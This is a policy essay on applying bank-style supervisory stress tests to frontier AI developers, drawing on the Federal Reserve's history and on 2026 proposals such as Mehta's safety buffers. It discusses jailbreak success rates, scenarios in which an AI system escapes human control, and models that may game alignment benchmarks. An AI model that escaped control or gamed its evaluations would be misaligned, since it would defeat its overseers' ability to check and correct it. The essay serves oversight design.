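# Stress Tests for AI Developers and Deployers: Proposals to Use Prescribed Severe Scenarios

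## What is a supervisory stress test, and what would it mean to give one to an AI developer?

A supervisory stress test is an exercise in which a public authority prescribes a severe hypothetical event, measures how each of a group of firms would fare in it, and acts on the result. The best-known examples are in banking. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, describes an imaginary recession and calculates how much capital the country's large banks would lose in it. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank run their own tests. Policy researchers and some official bodies now propose similar tests for developers, the companies that train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Some would also test deployers, which are organisations, including banks, that use AI models in their own services or operations.

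Bank supervisors devised this kind of stress test during a financial crisis to answer a question they could express in dollars. The government had money ready for any bank that did badly. An AI developer's circumstances differ in all three respects, so the history matters to anyone who wants to copy the test.

### The 2009 test

By early 2009 the United States was deep in recession and its banks had been writing off bad loans for more than a year. The government had guaranteed bank debts and put public capital into many banks, but private investors still held back. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2009) said this was because investors expected heavy losses and were unusually unsure how heavy they would be. They worried about the banks' capital, which is roughly the money that belongs to a bank's shareholders. Losses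 use it up first, and a bank that runs out of it cannot repay everyone it owes.

The Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators estimated the possible losses at the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. They gave every bank the same two scenarios for the economy in 2009 and 2010. One followed the consensus of private forecasters, and the other was called "more adverse". According to Ross, Rhee and Metrick in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises*, the consensus scenario had house prices falling by 14% in 2009 and unemployment averaging 8.8% in 2010, while the more adverse one had house prices falling by 22% and unemployment averaging 10.3%. Each bank estimated its own losses and income under both scenarios. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks reviewing the portfolios, correcting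 estimates that seemed too optimistic and comparing each bank's figures with the others'. They arrived at losses averaging 9.1% of all loans over two years, a higher rate than in any two-year period since 1920.

The regulators also set a pass mark. At the end of 2010 in the scenario, a bank had to have capital worth at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, counted according to how risky they are). Its common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, had to be worth at least 4% of those assets.

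On 7 May 2009 the regulators published the results bank by bank, a break with the usual secrecy of bank examinations. In the adverse scenario the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion. Nine already had enough capital, and the other ten needed a combined $185 billion. Those ten had covered $110 billion since the end of 2008, mostly by raising the money or signing contracts to do so, which left $75 billion. Each had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. The Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten had met their targets by the November deadline, mainly by issuing new shares, converting preferred shares into common ones and selling businesses.

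The Treasury had promised in advance to supply capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough privately. Investors therefore knew that any shortfall would be filled. Without that promise, an official announcement that a bank was short of capital might have started the very panic that the regulators hoped to end. No bank drew on the Treasury's programme for this purpose, although the tenth bank, GMAC, expected to fill its gap from a separate public fund for the car industry. The banks' starting capital also included money that the Treasury had injected before the test.

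It is hard to say how much of the recovery in confidence came from the test and how much from the Treasury's backstop, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2009 without the backstop. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, called the test one of the critical turning points of the crisis because it gave anxious investors credible information about losses. In a March 2010 speech reposted by ForexLive, Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, credited the Treasury's readiness to pay, investors' belief in the results, and the fact that some investors had feared worse. A later Federal Reserve account calls the backstop "undoubtedly an important element" and also credits the harsh scenario and the published results. *Stress Testing* (Feldberg, 2024), congressional testimony by a former Federal Reserve analyst who had covered several of the tested banks, also stresses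 publication. All of these accounts come from people who worked for the Federal Reserve, which led the test.

The capital backstop is an awkward precedent for AI. A regulator who announces that a developer has failed needs some way to fix the problem, and money will often not be enough. If a company cannot protect its models from theft, a capital injection might pay for better security, but the security would take time to build, and in the meantime thieves would know which company to target.

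### The annual cycle in the United States

Congress made the test permanent after the crisis. It now covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve tests the largest every year and most of the others every two years. The sequence is much the same as in 2009, except that the Federal Reserve now uses models it built itself instead of starting from the banks' estimates.

The 2026 cycle began with a draft scenario in October 2025, which the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized in February. In the scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The banks supplied data on their loans and investments, and the Federal Reserve projected their losses, income and capital over nine quarters. In results published in June, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected total losses of $708 billion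 across 32 banks, including $203 billion on credit cards. The banks' combined capital ratio (common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets) fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% in the projection, then recovered to 12.7% by the end. All 32 banks stayed above the required minimum of 4.5%, and First Citizens came closest to it with a low of 6.7%.

A bank that passes still faces a consequence. On top of the minimum, it must hold a "stress capital buffer" whose size depends on its own result. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

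*buffer = the larger of (a) the biggest fall in the bank's capital ratio during the scenario plus four quarters of dividends, and (b) 2.5%*

The more a bank's capital falls in the hypothetical recession, the more capital it must hold. The eight largest and most connected banks add a surcharge. The 2026 results are an exception, because the Federal Reserve has frozen the stress-test buffers until 2027 while it revises its models. From 2028, it will average each bank's two latest results. The board passed the reforms by 6 votes to 1, and they also open the scenarios and models to public comment every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

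An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A bank has lent 40 to companies and 120 to homebuyers, and owns some government bonds. Under the US rules most company loans count in full, most mortgages count at half their value and government bonds count at zero, so its risk-weighted assets are 40 + 60 = 100. Its capital is 12, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario it loses 5, after allowing for its income. Ignoring any change in its assets, it has 7 left, a ratio of 7%, and passes because the minimum is 4.5%. If it had lost 8, it would have ended with 4 and failed. If a year's dividends come to 0.5, the bank's buffer is 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and in ordinary times it must hold 4.5 + 5.5 = 10. It has 12, so it does not need to raise more capital.

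These figures all depend on the scenario. The Levy Economics Institute's note points out that the projected fall in bank capital shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. It attributes the change to higher projected income, and rising long-term interest rates were a key reason for that increase. The same high rates reduce the value of bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already own, but the test largely misses those losses. On this argument, the banks look stronger partly because of how the scenario was written.

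### The six parts of a stress test

The example has six parts: someone who writes the scenario, the scenario, the thing tested, a pass mark, a consequence and a rule about disclosure. A test of an AI developer would need all six. Two terms help describe these parts. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Containment means stopping a dangerous model from doing further harm by restricting it, withdrawing it or shutting it down.

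| Part | The bank in the example | What it might be for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario author | The central bank | A regulator, a government AI institute or a panel of outside experts |
| Scenario | A severe recession | An attempt to steal the weights, or the discovery of a dangerous ability in a model already in use |
| Thing tested | Capital left after losses | Security, or the speed and completeness of containment |
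| Pass mark | 4.5% of risk-weighted assets | Defeat of a mock attack, or withdrawal of the model within a set number of hours |
| Consequence | A buffer of 5.5 on top of the minimum | A deadline for repairs, or a bar on releasing stronger models until the developer has made them |
| Disclosure | The bank's result of 7%, for anyone to read | Full findings for the regulator and a short public summary |

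In such a test, an authority might give every developer the same scenario, in which an outside researcher shows on a Friday evening that the company's newest model, already used by millions of people, gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Examiners would time the developer as it confirmed the report, worked out who had received such help, and withdrew or restricted the model everywhere, all of which it would have to do within 24 hours. A developer that took three days would fail, and would get six months to fix whatever slowed it down before it could release a more capable model.

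The 24 hours, like the bank's 12 of capital, is an invented figure, and a real authority would have trouble choosing a better one. Bank supervisors had a milder form of this problem in 2009. Bernanke conceded that no single measure of capital adequacy was universally accepted, and regulators settled on 6% because existing rules already described a bank with that much capital as "well capitalized". An AI regulator would have no comparable existing standard to use.

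### Three meanings of "AI stress test"

People use the phrase "AI stress test" for different exercises. Engineers usually mean probing a model with difficult or hostile inputs until it makes errors or produces something dangerous. "Model evaluation" is a clearer name for that, because it examines what the model can do or tends to do. Financial regulators are more likely to mean testing a bank against a shock that involves AI, such as a crash in the shares of AI companies or an outage at a provider whose models many banks rely on. Bank supervisors have already looked at shocks other than recessions. In 2024, according to Feldberg, the European Central Bank was evaluating how a cyber attack would affect the banks it supervises.

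The proposals modelled on the 2009 test are about the AI developer as an organisation. They concern its security, staff and procedures, and whether someone there has both the authority and the technical means to switch off a product outside office hours. A good model evaluation cannot settle these matters. It might correctly show that a new model would greatly help criminals, while the company that owns the model cannot stop them from copying it. A well-defended company with a practised response team may also have evaluated its model badly and not know that there is anything to respond to.

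### Scenarios, probabilities and the missing balance sheet

A prescribed scenario is used to test what would happen to a firm if an event occurred, not to estimate how likely the event is. Bernanke described the 2009 exercise as a "what-if" and distinguished it from a forecast. The bank in the example ends up with 7% whether its recession has a one in ten or a one in a thousand chance of happening. If the possible events do not overlap, the chance that a firm fails is the sum of P(event) × P(failure | event) over all of them, where the second factor is the chance of failure if that event occurs. A stress test gives information about the second factor for one event, and none about the first. This is a limitation, but it also accounts for much of the method's appeal in AI, where people who disagree widely about the likelihood of a catastrophe can still agree to find out whether a developer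 could withdraw a dangerous model in a day. Whoever writes the scenario does need some idea of what is plausible. Bernanke explained in 2013 that the severe scenario for banks has to be at least as bad as a typical severe American recession since the Second World War, but AI has no comparable series of past disasters to draw on.

The analogy with banking is weakest in what the test measures. A bank's losses on credit cards, office buildings and derivatives are all in dollars, so the Federal Reserve can add them up and compare the total with the bank's capital, which can absorb losses of any kind. A developer also has a balance sheet, but many of the harms at issue would never appear on it. There is no common unit for the theft of a model's weights, a model's help to a terrorist, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and is hard to stop. Most of the victims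 would be outside the company, and the developer could come through such an event with its finances intact.

Bank supervisors have faced a smaller version of this difficulty. In 2009 Bernanke acknowledged that the test had not covered some operational, liquidity and reputational risks, and in 2013 he still said the scenarios could not fully capture operational and legal risks. A developer's gravest risks are largely operational, so a test for developers would have to start where the bank test is weakest. It would also have much less evidence to draw on. By 2013 the Federal Reserve was using records of more than 350 million consumer loans and over 40 models to turn a scenario into losses and income. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so examiners could seldom calculate how a developer would fare. They would have to watch it perform in an exercise or judge its plans.

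A test for developers would therefore need several pass marks, and a surplus on one would not make up for a shortfall on another. A bank can offset poor mortgages by holding more capital, but a developer that can shut down its model within an hour can't use that ability to stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

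## Who would write the scenarios, and who could make developers take part?

Whoever writes a stress test's scenario has a good deal of control over who passes. In banking, the regulator writes it, and has records of many recessions and a legal duty to run the test. For AI, a government could give the job to a regulator, the developers themselves, an independent expert body or a panel that includes insurers. Each has different knowledge and different reasons to prefer a mild or a harsh scenario. A more basic obstacle in the United States is that no authority yet appears to have the power to make a developer face a scenario it did not choose.

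### Four possible authors

A regulator would probably know the most about attackers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pointed out in its June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no private company can match. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) agrees that these are real assets but adds that the government lacks access to the models, methods for testing them and people with the developers' skills.

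A regulator will take the blame if a disaster follows an easy test, but failing a company means a fight with that company and its political allies. In one such fight, trade groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for more say in the rules, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The reforms of September 2026 gave the banks much of what they wanted. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against them, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests.

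Developers know their own models best, but they also have the clearest reason to write mild scenarios, which are easier to pass. A leading developer might still favour a harsh one if it already had the necessary defences and its rivals did not. EU rules already require developers to write their own scenarios, and California leaves them to design their own risk management. Bank regulators allow less freedom. Large American banks must test themselves, but the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule, explains that they must use the Federal Reserve's scenarios.

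An independent expert body could compare several developers and apply what it learned at one to another, if they gave it access. A body funded by developers' fees may hesitate to write a scenario they would fail, while one funded by donors who fear a catastrophe may lean towards severe scenarios. Outside specialists already evaluate models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun working with some who have access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls them "embedded evaluators". They could write scenarios, but no independent body currently sets one scenario for all developers. Khan questions whether a new private industry of assessors is worth building for only about five frontier developers, because government assessors might be faster and more independent.

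Insurers are experienced at estimating the losses from an event, but they have few AI claims to learn from. An insurer that sells cover against AI accidents gains from a harsh scenario, because it makes customers want more cover. If a regulator used the scenario to decide how much capital the insurer must hold, the insurer would also have a reason to prefer a mild one. On a panel with engineers and security officials, these biases might partly cancel out, or the members might settle on a scenario that none of them objected to. No such panel appears to exist for AI. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses in terrorism scenarios, but it writes those scenarios itself.

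### How the Federal Reserve sets severity by rule

A regulator can restrain itself, and resist pressure from others, by publishing rules for its scenarios before it writes them. The Federal Reserve did this in a 2013 policy statement on scenario design. Under its "recession approach", staff first choose a path for unemployment. They then choose broadly consistent paths for output and other measures of economic activity, because these measures have tended to move together in past downturns. The board may add "salient risks", which are features that reflect a higher than normal danger to banks at the time.

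The rules also include numerical guides, which narrow the range of values that staff can choose. The 2013 guide for unemployment amounts to this:

*peak unemployment = the larger of (a) the starting rate plus 3 to 5 percentage points, and (b) 10%*

If unemployment starts at 4.5%, adding 3 to 5 points gives at most 9.5%, so the 10% floor applies and unemployment rises by 5.5 points, as in the 2026 scenario. If it starts at 7%, a rise of 3 points is enough to reach 10%. The shock is therefore larger when the economy is doing well, which is when lenders are most likely to have grown careless.

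There is also a guide for house prices, and the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describe new guides for further domestic and international variables. The 2026 scenario followed these new guides. The guides leave room for judgment. For instance, the path of interest rates in the 2026 scenario helped make banks look stronger. Public comment is meant to be a further check, but the Federal Reserve received only five comments on its proposed 2026 scenarios. If an AI regulator invited comments, the best-informed ones would probably come from developers, who would also have the most to gain from a milder scenario.

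### What an AI scenario would have to fix

A scenario about the theft and misuse of a model would need values for at least four variables. The settings below are invented.

| Variable | Example of a setting | Who is likely to know most |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker resources | Ten professional hackers, $5 million and one bribed employee | Intelligence agencies |
| Model capability | The model can break into well-defended company networks without human help | The developer |
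| Speed of spread | Copies are running in three countries within 12 hours | Cloud computing companies |
| Time of discovery | The developer learns of the theft after three weeks | Firms that investigate break-ins |

No single author knows the most about all four. A regulator could still issue the scenario and collect the information it needs from the others. That seems the most sensible division of labour, since a developer's knowledge is useful even if its judgment about severity is suspect.

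Model capability seems the natural variable to set first, as unemployment is in stress tests for banks, but the other variables can't be derived from it. Economists can look up how house prices changed when unemployment rose, whereas there is no such record of whether better-funded thieves of AI models also go undetected for longer. The scenario writer would have to decide, and two competent writers could produce scenarios of very different severity.

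Loss-of-control scenarios are even harder to write. There may be no outside attacker, so the author would instead specify which computers, accounts and money the AI system could reach. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control, or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. A prescribed scenario avoids part of this problem because its author can stipulate that an AI system has escaped. But the scenario must also describe what the system can do, which requires someone with that knowledge.

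### Unreleased models

Developers have stronger models than any the public has seen, so an outside author may write scenarios for the wrong model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting by Axios's Madison Mills that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed some of that reporting. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training Anthropic's next model. The company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, which is roughly how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. A scenario author would want to know about such a delay, and outsiders know about this one because Amodei chose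 to write about it.

VandeHei and Allen also describe Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. An official who had drafted a scenario in October, with access only to public models, would have had little reason to include such an attack.

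The Federal Reserve's unemployment guide defines the shock relative to current conditions, which suggests a partial remedy. An AI scenario could likewise state that thieves copy the most capable model on the developer's servers on the day of the test, whether or not the developer has released it. Every developer would face the same event, as banks with different loans face the same recession, and the scenario's author would not need to know how capable each model was. This works well for theft but less well for misuse, because a misuse scenario has to name a dangerous ability, and a developer that has found one may prefer not to disclose it.

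Embedded evaluators could fill the gap if they were allowed to tell the scenario author what they see. OpenAI's blueprint would instead have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, develop its methods with the developers. Khan accepts that this would quickly give CAISI the expertise it needs, but points out that the government could acquire that expertise and evaluate models on its own. If the same partnership produced the scenarios, developers would be helping to design their own stress tests.

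A new model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside can use it, so the timing of a test matters too. Lotz reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. Two weeks is very little time to learn what a model can do, write a scenario around it and run a test, so an authority that wanted to act in that time would need a scenario ready beforehand.

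### What the law allows in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is in force and carries penalties. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), uses its title to describe the law's approach. Developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries give officials some view of unreleased models, although the developer decides what to assess.

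Singer and colleagues consider several questions still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a developer's safety framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. California could use its answers to press for better scenarios, for example by expecting frameworks to explain how the company would respond to a theft. It could not use SB 53 to test every developer against the same theft scenario and fail those that responded badly, because the law holds each developer to commitments that the developer wrote.

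New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states base their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those duties do not include responding to a scenario written by the state. The institute considers mandated transparency the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A prescribed scenario is a kind of prescriptive rule, but an authority could rewrite it every year, as the Federal Reserve does with its own scenarios.

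The federal government has asked developers to cooperate but has not required it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a testing framework by its deadline under an executive order of 2 June. The framework tests only whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and developers may decline to take part. It does not examine the security and procedures of the developers that agree. On 29 September the leading developers also signed a White House accord on policing themselves, but it is voluntary too and could not be used to make them take part in a scenario.

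Congress had passed nothing stronger by early December. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political intransigence in Washington even as the industry's warnings grew more urgent. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft with no legal force.

### Proposals for federal power

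Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would have to submit their models to CAISI for evaluation before release. This would be the first federal test that a developer could not refuse, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could proceed if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. She warns that if Congress did that before CAISI had working methods, there would be no usable replacement for the state rules.

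Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) made a stronger proposal in *Advanced AI Framework*, calling for duties to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks and to bring in external evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four areas that qualified third parties would test: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

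In November Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their risks, undergo outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a new model to build the next one, for 60 to 90 days by VandeHei and Allen's account. The fifth element is control over the pace of frontier development, and he suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he adds that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes that last point with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He is much less impressed by Anthropic's wider strategy of setting an example for the industry, and calls the standards it has reached "woefully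 inadequate".

None of Amodei's five elements is a prescribed scenario, so Congress would have to add a power to set one scenario for all companies. But a law along these lines would supply two things that a stress test needs and American law now lacks: an obligation to let outsiders test the company and a serious consequence for failing. The power to block training would matter most for risks that arise inside a company, because a ban on release comes too late for those.

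David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued, VandeHei and Allen report, that a big developer with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

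The point about fixed costs is fair, but a stress test need not apply to small companies. The Federal Reserve exempts smaller banks, and a test for the five or so frontier developers could also have a threshold. Even then, the test could harm competition. Khan compares similar requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leaders. The harm would depend on where the threshold was set and who paid for the test. A high threshold would also create a safety risk, because it could leave out developers of smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

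Regulators can also come under the influence of the companies they oversee, and this could easily happen when they write scenarios. Khan thinks a body that keeps revising its standards is continuously open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. Federal administrative law offers some protection, since an agency that changes a binding requirement must normally publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. She notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves this process out. An agency that followed this process would work much as the Federal Reserve now does, and developers could argue in public for an easier test, as banks can.

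## What would a developer have to demonstrate in order to pass?

A bank passes its stress test if it has enough capital left at the end of the scenario. An authority could set at least five kinds of pass mark for an AI developer. It could require that a model's safeguards hold under a set amount of attack, that a defined attacker fails to steal the model weights, that the company withdraws a dangerous model within a set time, that the company can pay for the harm, or that it has a shutdown plan and has tested it.

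### Five candidate pass marks

Safeguards are the easiest of these to quantify. They are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse to help with, for example, a chemical weapon. Testers write prompts designed to bypass them, called jailbreaks, and count how often these prompts work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes results from a November 2026 competition. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of the 24 models ranked, and in 11.4% against the least resistant.

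Even a 0.3% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of breaking the most resistant model at least once in about 230 attempts, and a 95% chance in 1,000. Against the least resistant model, six attempts would give better than even odds. A pass mark therefore has to state how many attempts the safeguards must withstand and how skilled the attackers are. Without such a limit, probably nobody would pass. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported that attackers in Gray Swan's competitions had broken all 50 of the AI agents they tried, from ten labs.

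Examiners could instead look for the breaking point. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes "reverse stress testing", in which analysts start from a firm's failure and work back to the conditions that would cause it. The method is useful when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which is the normal situation with AI agents, according to the monograph. A test of safeguards might find that five experts broke them after 4,000 attempts. That is more informative than a pass, but a regulator would still have to decide whether 4,000 was enough.

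Safeguards are of little use once someone has stolen the weights, because a thief can retrain the model to remove them. To pass a security test, a developer would have to show that it could stop a specified type of attacker. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points to five security levels from RAND, a US research organisation. No AI company at the time had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal staff. Such a test would cover theft of the model but not harm that customers do with the company's product.

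A time limit for withdrawing a dangerous model would test the organisation. In June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government imposed export controls. So a leading developer can switch off a leading model. But Anthropic did not have to discover a problem or debate whether it was serious enough to withdraw the models, and those steps might take most of the time in another emergency. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download could not pass, because it cannot recall the copies.

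The ability to pay for harm is closest to what bank supervisors measure, and the result would be in dollars. It would show whether victims could expect compensation, but a rich developer could pass while being careless. The result would also depend heavily on how severe the scenario was. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, easily passed their regulator's stress tests and then needed $191 billion of public money to stay solvent. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* explains that house prices fell by 13% in the tests' worst scenario but actually fell by 18%.

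A shutdown plan is the easiest thing to examine, because officials can start by reading it. Bank supervisors have made similar judgments. The Federal Reserve's reviews of large banks once included a qualitative assessment of governance and risk management, and a bank that failed it had to submit a new plan. Reading an AI developer's plan would not show whether it worked, so the company should also have to carry it out, ideally on a system that its own staff rely on every day. Even then, the examiners would learn little about whether the company would recognise when to use it.

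None of these marks would directly show how likely a model is to try to escape human control, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that likelihood. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even when a model does well on a developer's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether its training simply taught it to game them.

### Mehta's two layers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) goes much further in turning bank rules into numerical rules for AI. It starts from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across a whole sector, such as many banks making the same bad loans. The AI equivalent might be a jailbreak that works on several developers' models at once. The proposal applies to models that developers use internally, which are often their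 most capable and which most product rules don't cover.

The first layer is a system for reporting dangers and acting on them. Company testers, contractors, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs of loss of control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. A government coordinator would sort the reports by severity and send each one to a working group on cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or model theft and sabotage. The groups would be independent of the developers and would agree in advance on their first steps, such as isolating a network or revoking access. The coordinator would also look for problems that appear at two or more companies.

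Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, could receive the reports while CAISI does the technical work. Neither can compel developers to report incidents, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

The second layer sets "safety buffers". A bank's buffer is extra capital, whereas a developer's would consist of restrictions on the model and more testing. Three metrics determine its size. The first is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), a rough measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

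*ECAR = C × A × R*

C is the computing power used to train the model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the sector. R is the model's reach, also from 0 to 1, based on how many users and other systems it could affect compared with the most widely deployed model.

The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model:

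*CRTH = the sum, over all groups of testers, of hours × independence × access*

Testers' independence is weighted up to 1, for complete outsiders. Their access is weighted 1 if they can see the model's internals, 0.7 if they can retrain it, 0.4 if they can send it unusually many queries, and 0.2 if they have ordinary access. These weights are placeholders.

The third metric is the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), which also ranges from 0 to 1. It summarises how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and restrains its use of tools when testers give it hostile prompts or long tasks. Mehta does not give a formula for combining these results.

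### The worked example

Mehta applies the metrics to an imaginary "Model X", an AI research agent with about 400 users inside a large developer. It can use many tools and work on long tasks. It also writes code into a pipeline that feeds the company's products, which gives it more reach than a purely internal system would have. The best estimates give:

*ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵*

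The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so on these figures Model X would escape it. But the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, and the coordinator scores uncertain factors at the top of their plausible range:

*ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵*

Model X is now in the strictest tier. Mehta blames the developer's partial disclosure, on the principle that secrecy should put developers at a disadvantage. But even if the developer disclosed everything about the tools, fixing autonomy at 0.70, the uncertainty about reach would still leave ECAR at 5.25 × 10²⁵, just inside the strictest tier.

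Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the model is 412 hours short. It also has an ARS of 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The developer must isolate the agent from most of the network and stop it writing to the product pipeline until an independent audit is complete. The developer also may not give the agent more users or tools, and outsiders must evaluate the model before anyone reconsiders its tier.

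All the thresholds are illustrative, but the example shows that CRTH measures effort. The developer could make up the missing 412 hours by having its own team work about 1,370 more, even if the team found nothing or fixed nothing it found. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer and treats a low score as a sign of uncertainty. That is reasonable for deciding how cautious to be, but CRTH is a weak pass mark by itself.

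A different problem with ECAR is that it scores autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems. If a competitor releases a much more autonomous agent, Model X's score falls even though the model is as dangerous as before. If all developers' agents became more autonomous at the same time, their scores might not change. Mehta wants the scale to move with the sector, but the proposal partly compensates for this with a "Capability Surge Index", which would combine the growth of ECAR across the largest developers with results from capability tests. The index would prompt the coordinator to consider tighter rules when progress speeds up.

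### Living wills and exercises

Mehta finds AI counterparts for six bank mechanisms: the buffers, stricter rules for the most important companies, requirements that tighten during surges, public disclosure, "living wills", and regulators with their own technical experts. Stress testing is not one of the six, although Mehta lists it among the tools that strengthen individual banks.

A living will is a large bank's plan for its own orderly failure. The AI version is a plan, with advance commitments, for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Writing one can expose unnoticed dependencies, such as an internal security tool that stops working when the model does. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included commitments to pause, which the company replaced in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Mehta thinks this makes a formal shutdown plan more necessary.

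The closest thing to a stress test is a programme of exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. The suggested scenarios are an insider trying to smuggle data out through a developer's internal agent, a compromise of the software used in training, and a sudden jump in capabilities at several companies. Observers would measure time to triage (how long it takes to assess a report and decide who handles it) and dwell time (how long an intruder stays in the system). They would also record how widely participants adopted the recommended fixes and how good their disclosures were.

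The exercises have no pass mark. Their results would help adjust the buffers and the working groups' plans, and compare the new system with current practice, so the exercises would test the government's coordinator at least as much as the developers. An authority that wanted a supervisory stress test could reuse the scenarios and the timed format, but would have to add a standard for each company to meet.

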